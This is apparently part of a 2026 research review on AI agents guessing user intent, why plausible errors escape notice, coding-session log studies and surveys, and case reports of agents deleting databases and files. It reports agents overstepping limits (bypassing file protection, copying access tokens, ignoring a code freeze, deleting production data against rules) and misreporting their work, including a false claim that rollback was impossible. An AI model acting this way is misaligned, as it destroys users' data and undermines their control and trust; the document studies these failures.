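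If long-task training made models more proactive in general, we might expect K3 to have led in all three tests, which it didn't. But the other two models may have had just as much of this training, so the comparison can't show whether the training has that effect. When the project's instructions explicitly banned getting around file protection, the other two models stopped, but K3 sometimes still did it. K3 was breaking a rule rather than guessing wrong, though a strong habit of finishing the job could explain both.

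Other developers have reported similar behavior. Lim and Neo quote OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exceeded the user's authorization "to keep a task running". In one case, a user asked it only to keep a job alive, and when the job stalled, it copied access tokens to another computer to restart it. A model that has learned to value finishing tasks would be expected to do this, but OpenAI's account doesn't link the behavior to a stage of training. To test Moonshot's explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one on short tasks and one on long tasks, with the same total amount of training and kind of reward. The explanation would have much better support if the copy trained on long tasks made more unrequested edits when users only asked questions.

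### Competence or persuasion

Wrong guesses may look right because models are good at most of the task. An agent that builds the wrong kind of page navigation still writes clean code, tests it and describes it accurately. Its interpretation of the request also looks reasonable, because it picked the most plausible one. If this explanation is correct, wrong guesses would look convincing even if training never rewarded persuasion and raters could perfectly judge everything except the user's private intent.

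This is the simpler explanation for misread intent, and together with rewards for guessing it explains most of the experimental findings in earlier sections. It doesn't explain the 2024 results, where people accepted more wrong answers although the models were hardly more accurate. The programming result is the weaker evidence for learned persuasion, because a model trained to pass simple tests will also get past people who check programs with simple tests. The invented evidence in the reading task is harder to attribute to competence.

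If training has taught an agent to win approval, its work should be best in the parts that raters check, such as the summary and the simplest tests, and noticeably worse elsewhere. A merely competent agent should do about equally well in the parts nobody checks. Reviewers could test which of the two accounts fits by inspecting parts of the work at random, including parts that users rarely open.

An agent's own uncertainty can also help explain why its wrong guess looks like correct work. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions and can evaluate their own answers. If an agent's internal signals indicate doubt about its reading of a request but its report to the user mentions none, training may have rewarded it for sounding sure. If the signals indicate no doubt, the agent has probably just misjudged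 what the user wanted.

The most direct experiment would repeat the before-and-after comparison with requests whose intended meaning only the user knows. Researchers would save copies of a model before and after it trains on human ratings, then look only at runs in which both copies acted on the same wrong guess. Because the guess would be the same, any rise in how often users accepted the work would have to come from how the trained copy carried it out or described it. If users accepted both versions equally often, the guess itself would have convinced them.

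## Human studies: why plausible errors are harder to notice

The user with the folder of drafts knows which one they meant, but they may not think of it when they check the agent's work. The claim that plausible errors are harder to notice means that, once an agent has made an error, the user is less likely to notice it if it fits a sensible reading of the request than if it fits only the words. This comparison assumes that both errors do the same damage and show up in the same place, and that the user spends the same amount of time looking. The claim doesn't imply that plausible errors are more common or do more harm.

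### Common sense and private intentions

Common sense is enough to catch most literal misreadings. If the agent deletes a file that the user edited this morning, even a colleague who never read the request can tell from the result that something is wrong. A plausible wrong guess, such as deleting the January draft when the user meant a different one, conflicts only with what the user had in mind. To notice the error, the user must have had a particular draft in mind, still remember which one, and check which file is gone.

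*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) summarizes research by Abigail Sellen on when people can notice an error from its outcome. They must have expected a particular outcome, be able to observe the real one, pay it enough attention and relate it to what they expected. Any of these conditions can fail when an agent guesses what a user meant. Users may not have decided on some details before seeing the result, and then they can easily mistake the agent's choice for their own. After a run of several hours, they may remember the words of the request better than what they pictured when they wrote it. If they asked the agent to delete a draft, they may check only that a draft is gone.

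Other people can't make this comparison unless the user tells them what they meant. In *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* (1994), a study of errors that people made while using computers, half of the errors could be detected only by the users. The computer system helped detect no more than 22%. Users caught 96.5% of the errors in everyday work but fewer in the laboratory, and errors in complex tasks were harder to detect.

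When an agent writes to someone else on the user's behalf, a wrong guess is even harder for the recipient to notice. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a chain of messages in which an AI assistant gives an unclear request its more consequential meaning and writes accordingly, and nothing in the exchange shows that it chose between meanings.

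### Slips and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason distinguished slips, in which someone has the right plan but carries it out wrongly, from mistakes, in which they do exactly what they planned but the plan is wrong. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) uses the example of making coffee. Someone who absentmindedly puts milk in the machine instead of water has made a slip, while someone who boils the water first because they wrongly think coffee is made that way has made a mistake.

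People can notice a slip while they are acting because it conflicts with their intention, but they can notice a mistake only from its result because the action is what they intended. A Flight Safety Foundation publication quotes Reason's view that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and "can pass unnoticed for long periods".

Alexander describes two experiments that measured how often people caught each kind of error. In 1984, Allwood had 16 people think aloud while solving two statistics problems. In 1987, Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while looking things up in a database, under two conditions that gave them different kinds of practice. The table gives the share of errors that people missed. In a rule-based mistake, someone applies a familiar rule to a case it doesn't fit. In a knowledge-based mistake, they have no rule for a new problem and work it out wrongly.

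| Experiment | Slips missed | Rule-based mistakes missed | Knowledge-based mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood | 13% | 48% | – |
| Rizzo, first condition | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Rizzo, second condition | 5% | 6% | 32% |

An agent that deletes the January draft because "the old one" usually means the oldest file has made something like a rule-based mistake. Allwood's participants missed nearly half of the rule-based mistakes, but Rizzo's missed them about as often as they missed slips. Both experiments were small, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

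Alexander also analyzed 245 incidents reported by airline pilots. Many of the mistakes came from misunderstandings between pilots and air traffic controllers about clearances and intentions. Controllers caught 60.5% of the slips and 55.6% of the mistakes, while the pilots who made them caught 14.0% and 18.9%. Who caught the error did not differ significantly between kinds of error. But a pilot has little reason to report a slip that they corrected at once, and can't report an error that nobody noticed. Sellen's diary study, *Detection of Everyday Errors*, which collected nearly 600 errors, has the same limitation.

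A bigger problem with applying this research to AI agents is that, in the two laboratory experiments, the person who made the error also had to catch it. When an agent guesses wrong, the user checks the result. The agent's actions match its plan, which may help explain why agents so often overlook their early misreadings, but the result conflicts with what the user intended. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which people observing others caught mistakes more easily than slips. The observers also did better if they were experts and if they were watching when the error happened.

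An outsider such as an air traffic controller may be good at noticing errors because the controller knows which altitude they assigned and can see which altitude the aircraft is flying at. A user also knows what they asked for but usually has to go and look at what the agent did. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that as agents become more autonomous, they can work through many steps without any failure becoming visible to the user.

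### Errors that are nearly right

People can see a result without recognizing an error in it. In a 1981 experiment that Alexander describes, 36 marine engineers made 86 errors while dealing with faults in a simulated supertanker engine control room. Alexander concludes that people sometimes miss an error because what they see partly matches what they expect.

People can miss an error even when they know the right answer. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes how Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, the Moses illusion, in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, then included four such questions. Participants still gave the expected answer 52.3% of the time, despite knowing enough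 to spot the problem. In another experiment, participants judged whether statements were true. Putting the wrong name at the start of a statement drew attention to it, but participants still missed the error 26.5% of the time.

Moses is a convincing substitute for Noah because both are Old Testament figures who received instructions from God. Hardly anyone would overlook the error if the question named Napoleon. The January draft is similarly easy to confuse with the March rewrite because both are superseded drafts of the same report. A user who reads "I've deleted the old draft" may check only that the job is finished, much as the participants focused on finding a number. If the agent instead asks whether January was the right draft, the user's task is more like judging the statement, but even the people who did that often overlooked the wrong name.

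However, these participants were answering someone else's trivia questions, so the wrong name could not affect any plans of their own. A user who was about to reopen the January draft would have good reason to read the agent's message carefully.

### Believing that the request was clear

Users have less reason to check an agent's interpretation if they think they made themselves clear, and people tend to overestimate how clear they are. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had people say ambiguous sentences to a listener while trying to convey one particular meaning, then estimate whether the listener had understood. The speakers consistently overestimated how often the listener understood.

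Keysar told the University of Chicago Chronicle that the speakers overestimated their success even after a warning. They did so more often when the structure of the sentence was ambiguous than when a single word was. The structure of "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle" is ambiguous, for example, because either person could be on the bicycle. Keysar attributes the overestimation to an illusion of control, like that of people who think they are more likely to win a lottery if they pick the numbers themselves. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not systematically overestimate how well the speaker had conveyed it. A colleague who knows what the user wants may therefore be a better judge than the user of whether the request was clear.

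The same thing happens when people hand over real work. *The Illusion of Understanding* describes a study of hospital interns who handed their patients over to the next intern at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern didn't know which information the departing intern considered most important, though both thought the handoff had gone well.

Familiarity seems to make the problem worse. *The Illusion of Understanding* cites evidence that speakers overestimate their success even more with close friends. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more when listening to Spanish than to a Chinese dialect, because Spanish made them more confident. Users may feel similarly confident with an agent that writes fluently and remembers earlier conversations, but these studies only looked at communication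 between people.

### How people review AI-written work

In the evaluator experiment described earlier, people accepted more wrong answers from models that training had made more persuasive, which suggests that fluency makes errors easier to miss. Everyone had the same time limit for a given task, so the experiment doesn't show how much time pressure contributed.

Explanations from an AI system don't necessarily make reviewers more cautious. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared three ways of showing software developers an AI system's reviews of code changes. The developers followed the system's recommendations most often when it gave some explanation but not a full one. They took longest with full explanations, but the differences in time were not statistically significant. Following a correct recommendation is the right response, so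 how often developers followed recommendations is better evidence of their trust than of whether they caught errors.

Trust can also determine whether a reviewer checks anything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. In 40 reviews, the model was told that 3% of the work contained errors, when the true rate was 30%. It looked nothing up in 29 of them. When it was told the true rate, it looked something up in all 40. The reviewer's instructions stated the cost of checking, so skipping the check may have been sensible given the false rate.

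Human users rarely know an agent's error rate. They judge it from the errors they notice, so they underestimate it when they miss some. If they respond to this low estimate as the model responded to the false number, they will check less and miss even more errors.

### How fewer errors can leave more hidden ones

An agent that makes fewer errors can still leave more that nobody notices. If *e* is the share of tasks with an error, and *d* is the share of those errors that the user notices, then

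share of tasks with an unnoticed error = *e* × (1 − *d*)

The table compares an agent that follows requests literally with one that infers intent, using invented numbers.

| Per 1,000 tasks | Literal agent | Intent-inferring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) |
| Share of errors noticed | 95% | 60% |
| Noticed errors | 95 | 24 |
| Unnoticed errors | 5 (0.5%) | 16 (1.6%) |

The intent-inferring agent makes two-fifths as many errors as the other agent, but the user misses more than three times as many. The user notices only about a quarter as many errors from it, so it seems four times as reliable. If the user then relaxes and catches only 40% of its errors, the number of unnoticed errors rises from 16 to 24.

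The intent-inferring agent may still be the better choice. Suppose a noticed error causes the user 1 unit of trouble and an unnoticed one causes *h* units. The literal agent's errors then cause 95 + 5*h* units, and the intent-inferring agent's cause 24 + 16*h*. These are equal when *h* is about 6.5. If *h* is 2, the intent-inferring agent causes about half as much trouble as the literal agent. If *h* is 20, because an unnoticed error permanently destroys something the user needs, the literal agent causes less.

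The comparison also depends on how much harder the plausible errors are to notice. The literal agent makes 2.5 times as many errors, so the agent that infers what the user meant leaves more unnoticed only if users are more than 2.5 times as likely to miss each of its errors. In the invented example, they are eight times as likely. Allwood's participants were 3.7 times as likely to miss a rule-based mistake as a slip, which is also above 2.5. For Rizzo's participants, the ratio was close to one, so the literal agent would leave more errors unnoticed. These experiments measured how well people caught their own errors, so the ratios could be quite different for users checking an agent's work.

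### Direct evidence and exceptions

No published experiment seems to compare how often users notice literal and plausible misreadings of their own requests. To run one, researchers would need to record what each person meant before the agent started. They could then give some people a literal misreading and others a plausible one, with equally visible and harmful results. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are, so the misreadings should ideally come from real runs. The claim that plausible misreadings are harder to notice is well motivated, but the evidence for it is indirect.

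*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In the study, 73 experienced users of AI agents read short scenarios and rated how easy different kinds of failure would be to notice, on a five-point scale. People generally considered the more serious failures harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across 23 categories. They rated taking a consequential action without asking, which often involves inferring permission, as both serious and hard to notice.

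People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. We would expect some of this gap if failures were hard to notice, because people who missed one would say they had never experienced it. The ratings measure what people expect to notice rather than what they do notice, and the 23 categories don't separate literal misreadings from plausible ones.

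Conversation logs also provide limited evidence that plausible errors are harder to notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One common type of failure was the "silent mismatch", a plausible response to a goal the user didn't have. But a failure counts as this type only if nobody pointed out the mismatch, so its frequency can't show that mismatches are harder to notice than other failures. Many users may also have noticed a problem and left without mentioning it. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log contains no reaction to the AI's response. Among longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign fell to 50%.

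Some literal misreadings also go unnoticed. Suppose a user tells an agent to "back up the files in this folder", and it copies the files but skips the subfolders. Hardly anyone would want that, but the user may not find out until the disk fails. Omissions are often hard to notice. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors, 37% of them missed doses, and the nine nurses who made the errors noticed none of them. Errors can also go unnoticed in large amounts of data, as the dates did in published lists of genes.

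Plausible errors can still be obvious. The developer who wanted pagination and got endless scrolling would see the difference as soon as they tried the page. Users may also notice a near miss and decide not to complain. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), one person said that an agent's results were "a bit different from the thing I wanted" but had no major errors. If that person had said nothing to the agent, it would have looked from the session log as though they hadn't noticed.

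## Logs and surveys of everyday use

Some developers publish logs of their sessions with coding agents along with their code. The requests in these logs come from people doing their own work, whereas researchers in the controlled experiments made requests vague on purpose. But a log records only what the developer typed and what the agent did. If the developer fixes a mistake by hand without mentioning it, or never notices it, the log looks the same as if the agent had got it right.

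### How the 20,574-session study found its cases

The sessions that Tang and colleagues analyzed come from 1,639 software projects and date from September 2024 to April 2026. Developers had saved 14,789 of them with SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The other 5,785 come from an early version of the collection that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced. In about 12,200 sessions the agent worked inside a code editor such as Cursor, and in about 8,300 it worked in a command-line terminal, as Claude Code usually does.

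A language model, GPT-5.4, read each full session and listed the episodes in which the agent had failed to do what the developer said or meant. It could list an episode only if the developer had corrected the agent or objected, and it had to quote the messages that showed this. This first pass produced 29,896 episodes. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotes supported each claim and removed nearly half of the episodes, leaving 16,118.

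Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for episodes the model had missed, and rated its coverage at 1.77 out of 2 on average. The model then labeled the form, cause and severity of the failure in each episode. On a sample of 100 episodes, its labels matched two researchers' consensus labels 84% of the time for form, 72% for cause and 64% for severity.

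### Broken instructions outnumber misreadings

About 30% of the episodes have more than one label for what went wrong, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editors | Terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
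| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or a technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Developers objected most often because the agent had broken a constraint they had stated, and less often because it had misread their intent. In 73.68% of the episodes with a broken constraint, the agent had failed to follow a clear instruction. For example, agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop, or marked tasks as done without the approval that the developer required. Getting better at inferring unstated wishes would not have helped much, because the developers had already said what they wanted.

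These figures are evidence against the claim that plausible wrong guesses are the characteristic failure of agents, if "characteristic" means most common. Going beyond the request is scope creep, so it counts here as a plausible wrong guess, along with misread intent. About 33% of episodes involved at least one of the two, after allowing for overlap. Adding every episode in which the agent's default overrode the developer's stated preference would raise the total to at most 36%, still less than the share that involved broken constraints.

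Misreadings were common, occurring in more than a quarter of the recorded episodes, but the share of plausible wrong guesses in the strict sense may be smaller. Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% of the misreadings to an underspecified instruction, which is about 12% of all episodes. This could be an underestimate, because in about a quarter of all episodes the model couldn't identify the cause of the failure from the log.

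### Misreadings, overreach and stubborn defaults

Tang and colleagues describe misread intent as a plausible way of filling in a vague request, as in the pagination case mentioned earlier. A developer working on a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent replied that it would add pagination and make the page scrollable, then built infinite scrolling. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that there was no need to. The agent had hinted at the scrolling in its first reply, but it had also called the feature pagination, so the developer could easily have missed the difference.

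In another session, a developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was "showing landscape". The agent took this as a complaint and switched the presentation to a 4:3 format, which it called portrait, although a 4:3 slide is wider than it is tall. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in 16:9 landscape, so slide 2 may have been the only slide that looked right.

The slide episode counts as both a misreading and overreach, since the agent misunderstood a question and then made a change that nobody had requested. Across sessions, the two occurred together 1.39 times as often as they would if they were unrelated (a lift of 1.39). If 30% of sessions contained a misreading and 10% contained overreach, for example, 3% would contain both by chance, and a lift of 1.39 would raise this to about 4.2%. But a session counts as containing both even if a single episode received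 both labels, so the lift may partly reflect such episodes rather than misreadings that led to overreach later in the session.

Agents also sometimes stuck to their usual way of working when the developer had ruled it out. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.91% of the broken constraints to such defaults. Some agents refused to use an available model because their knowledge of models was out of date. Others padded scripts that the developer wanted kept minimal, for example with checks on data that had already been validated. One declined to take a screenshot although it had a tool for it. The category is small partly because it requires an explicit constraint, so it would not include an agent that picks its usual library when the developer has said nothing about libraries.

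### Which mistakes agents corrected themselves

Only 1,504 episodes, or 9.33%, ended with a visible fix in the same conversation. Many of the others were probably fixed too, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a fix. In 91.49% of the visible fixes, the agent corrected the problem after the developer pushed back. In 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99%, about 45 episodes, the agent corrected itself without prompting.

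Agents did much better with operational errors, such as a wrong file path or a command written for a different kind of terminal, correcting 20.21% of them unprompted. (This must also be a share of the visible fixes, because a fifth of all operational errors would be about 90 episodes, twice the total number of self-corrections.) A terminal usually returns an error message as soon as a command fails, but if an agent builds infinite scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages, it gets no sign of the mistake until the developer complains.

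Both percentages are probably lower than the true rates of self-correction. The study includes only episodes in which the developer objected, so it leaves out most mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone mentioned them.

In 90.50% of the episodes, the agent only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. In 8.44%, it did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a build, and in 11 episodes (0.07%) the damage was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 involved an agent crossing an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation. Severity was one of the hardest things to label. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis of 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they reported only that the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%.

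The low figures also depend on developers being present to object. Developers tend to give agents broader tasks in terminals than in editors, and 7.82% of the terminal episodes with damage affected something outside the project, such as a cloud service, compared with 1.60% of those in editors.

### Carry-over between sessions and changes over time

After a session with at least one episode of trouble, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Each kind of failure also tended to be followed by more of the same kind. An agent that never learns a project's conventions would produce this pattern, but so would a difficult project or a developer who complains readily.

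Episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The fitted trend was a drop of about eight episodes per 100 messages over 300 days. Better agents may explain much of the decline, but so may the growing use of terminals, where there were about five episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13 in editors.

The share of episodes involving broken constraints or inaccurate reports also grew, while the share involving faulty code, wrong diagnoses or overreach shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and finished tasks more than keeping to a developer's constraints or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure.

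Misread intent fell slightly as a share of all episodes, but its share did not change by a statistically significant amount within editors or terminals. The overall fall probably reflects the shift toward terminals, where misreadings make up a smaller share. If agents increasingly failed by misreading people as their other skills improved, we would expect the share to have risen clearly in both settings, but it had not done so in either by April 2026.

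A newer model can go beyond the user's request more often than the one it replaces. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's risks, OpenAI says that in agentic coding tests the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed what the user intended by taking, or trying to take, actions the user had not asked for. OpenAI adds that the absolute rates remain low. The comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on users noticing the extra actions, but "beyond the user's intent" covers both reasonable guesses about permission and actions that no user would want.

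### The errors nobody mentioned

The study's most serious limitation is that it misses every error the developer didn't notice or mention. If plausible wrong guesses are harder to notice than other failures, the table above will understate them.

Even a moderate bias could change the ranking. The logs contain about 70 misreadings for every 100 broken constraints, so misreadings would be the more common failure if developers were less than 70% as likely to mention a misreading as a broken constraint. Suppose that developers mention 90% of broken constraints and 60% of misreadings (these numbers are invented). The 38 broken constraints in every 100 recorded episodes would then represent about 42 real ones, and the 27 misreadings about 45.

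Tang and colleagues give some reason to expect a bias in this direction. They think developers readily complain about broken constraints and overreach, so the logs capture these more fully than failures a developer can quietly work around, such as a minor bug fixed in the editor. Nobody has measured how often developers mention misreadings.

In 19.60% of the episodes that the second pass discarded, the model had flagged a misreading of the developer's intention, but the developer had never corrected the agent. In another 14.97%, the model had flagged an action that nobody requested, again without any sign that the developer minded. Together, these were nearly 4,800 episodes. Tang and colleagues attribute these flags to the model's own expectations of how an agent should behave, and they were right to discard claims that the log couldn't support. But a wrong guess that the developer missed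 would look the same in the log. Researchers would have to ask the developers what they had meant to tell the two apart.

The sessions also come only from people who chose to publish their logs. These people are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most developers are, and their projects don't include companies' private code.

### Pushback and discarded code in SWE-chat

By September 2026, Baumann and colleagues had expanded their collection to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. It overlaps with the data Tang and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent. In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

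Baumann and colleagues found pushback after 45.7% of prompts, while Tang and colleagues found only about five episodes per 100 messages in terminals, mainly because they counted different things. Tang and colleagues counted a dispute once, however many messages it took, and only if quotes from the conversation showed that the agent had gone wrong. Baumann and colleagues labeled every message, and their category of corrections includes messages in which the developer supplies missing information or suggests a different approach. A developer who sees a first version and asks for a smaller heading may be adding a wish they didn't have before. The 45.7% therefore measures how much steering agents get, and is far too high to be an estimate of how often they guess wrong.

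In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last thing the agent did was present a finished plan, although presenting plans made up only 0.1% of agents' tool use. A plan lets developers see how the agent has understood the request before it changes any code, and they seem to use this opportunity to stop it. Developers also notice some misreadings while the agent is working. One developer asked for an update to a README file, saw the agent start running installation commands instead, stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

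In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into the version that the developer saved to the project. Developers decided not to keep most of the rest. In a check of 100 such deletions, 92 did not reappear in the saved version in any form. Developers may discard code because the agent misunderstood them, but also because it didn't work, they changed their minds or they only wanted to try something out.

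In the first release, in April 2026, the figure was 44.3%. Agents may have improved since, but the two figures also describe different groups of developers and tools. The number of sessions in the collection more than tripled between them, and the share from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

Developers may also keep lines that aren't what they wanted. When agents wrote at least 99% of the saved code, 65.0% of their lines survived, compared with 55.9% when developers wrote part of it themselves. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agents may have come closer to what the developers wanted in those mostly agent-written sessions, or that the developers may have checked the code less carefully. An automatic scan gives some support to the second explanation, as it found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the mostly agent-written code and 0.15 in the jointly written code.

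The worst sessions may be missing, because the log never reaches the public project if a developer abandons everything the agent did. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If abandoned failures made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

### What developers report in surveys

Surveys can pick up errors that developers noticed but never mentioned to the agent. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of respondents said they run into "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" (ADTmag, 2026). This was the most common complaint, and 45.2% also complained that debugging AI-generated code takes more time.

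The survey doesn't show whether an "almost right" answer contained a small bug or solved a slightly different problem from the one the developer had. The 66% is also a share of people rather than answers, so it would include someone who had the problem once a month. The complaint was mostly about older kinds of tools. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that only 31% of respondents used AI agents in 2025. A smaller survey put the share at 59% by April 2026.

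The latest survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), received 30,903 responses and asked when developers trust what AI produces. Of those who answered this question, 48.0% said they trust it when they can easily verify the output, and only 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow combines all the answers that express some trust to get 87%, compared with 31% the year before. Much of that increase may come from the question's new wording, because a developer who distrusts AI in general can still trust an answer they have just checked. Our World in Data also notes that the respondents are not a random sample of developers, since frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey.

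Developers also seem to use AI mostly where they can judge the result. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, while 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Knowing the area should help them notice when an agent has built the wrong thing. But the easiest way to verify code is to check that it runs, and that check would not have caught the mistake in the page of memes with infinite scrolling.

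## Case reports of destructive actions on assumed permission

Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 of their 16,118 episodes, so most of what we know about such damage comes from case reports. Typically, someone loses data and posts about it on X or Reddit, and the press picks up the story. The user or company involved is the best source because they know what they asked for and can see what the agent did, but they usually have to infer why.

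In these incidents, the agent may have inferred permission from the goal, picked the wrong object or environment, ignored an explicit limit, or run into a technical fault. Some incidents involve more than one of these. One of the best-known may not have involved an AI agent.

### Permission inferred from the goal

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart, where Fowler already had an account, for $31.43, including delivery and other charges. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert, and the order went through. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

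This incident is the closest of these to a plausible wrong guess. Some people who ask an assistant to find cheap eggs for delivery want it to order them, but Fowler only wanted to see the options. The mistake cost him little, but an agent could make the same inference about a flight or a laptop, which would cost much more.

A much more damaging case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS had given a routine task to the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found that the login details a program was using didn't match the ones it needed, and it tried to fix this by deleting the storage volume that held the company's database. The deletion took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, and car rental companies couldn't see their bookings. PocketOS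 recovered its data two days later.

When Jer Crane, the company's founder, asked the agent to explain, it wrote that "you never asked me to delete anything" and that it had decided to do so on its own. If this is accurate, the agent inferred permission from the goal of clearing an obstacle, much as DWIM began deleting a whole disk because it was looking for a command that would work. But the deletion wasn't a reasonable reading of the request. Crane may well have wanted the mismatch fixed, but hardly anyone would give up a customer database to fix it. The agent also ignored a rule against destructive actions without explicit permission.

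Press accounts of the PocketOS incident disagree on details, sometimes within a single article. Mallett writes in the introduction that Anthropic operates Cursor, but in the body writes only that Cursor runs on Anthropic's model, which is correct. Mallett also reports that PocketOS recovered its data, but quotes Crane saying that three months of reservations "are gone". Both can be true if Crane wrote before the recovery, but an account with only the quote would make the loss seem permanent.

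### The wrong object or environment

In July 2026, a developer was reworking some pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. Antipov (2026) describes what happened next in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), based on the developer's Reddit post.

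The agent ran a command in Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma reset all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from an outdated set of files. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma didn't recreate the table of blog posts because the old files didn't include it.

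After a series of routine progress messages, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Most of the information was recoverable from backups and other sources, but the developer had to rebuild the site.

The developer had authorized work on the live database, so the agent didn't have to assume it had access. It must have either mistaken the live database for a disposable one or not known what Prisma does to a shadow database. Neither mistake is about what the developer wanted. Unlike in UnderSpecBench, vague wording doesn't seem to have been the problem.

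Other agents have made similar mistakes with folders. Futurism reports that the developer Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to "organize" his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder containing nearly two decades of family photos. The agent told him that its script had mistaken the folder for a separate, empty one. In August 2026, an agent mistook a developer's home directory, which holds a user's personal files, for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

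Sometimes the user knows something that would have changed the agent's choice. In another incident, Claude Code deleted a developer's live setup, including 2.5 years of records in the database and its snapshots. Ferreira, a writer for Tom's Hardware, faults the developer for assuming that the agent would understand what the existence of a second website meant. He thinks a junior administrator wouldn't have understood it either. This case is closer to an underspecified instruction than the other folder and database cases, because a sentence from the developer might have prevented the loss.

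The case of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is harder to classify. In November 2026, he asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) ("You have the right to be angry") reports that the agent accidentally deleted the final version of his fall syllabus and a set of class notes, and left him a message that they couldn't be restored. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he got the files back through Dropbox.

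It isn't clear why changing page numbers led to a deletion. The agent may have been clearing temporary files and picked the wrong ones, or a script may have malfunctioned. Baude had authorized changes to some old notes, but there is no sign that the agent thought he wanted his current syllabus deleted.

### An explicit limit ignored

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to make any more changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had deleted the data and that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, couldn't recover it. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway,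 and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

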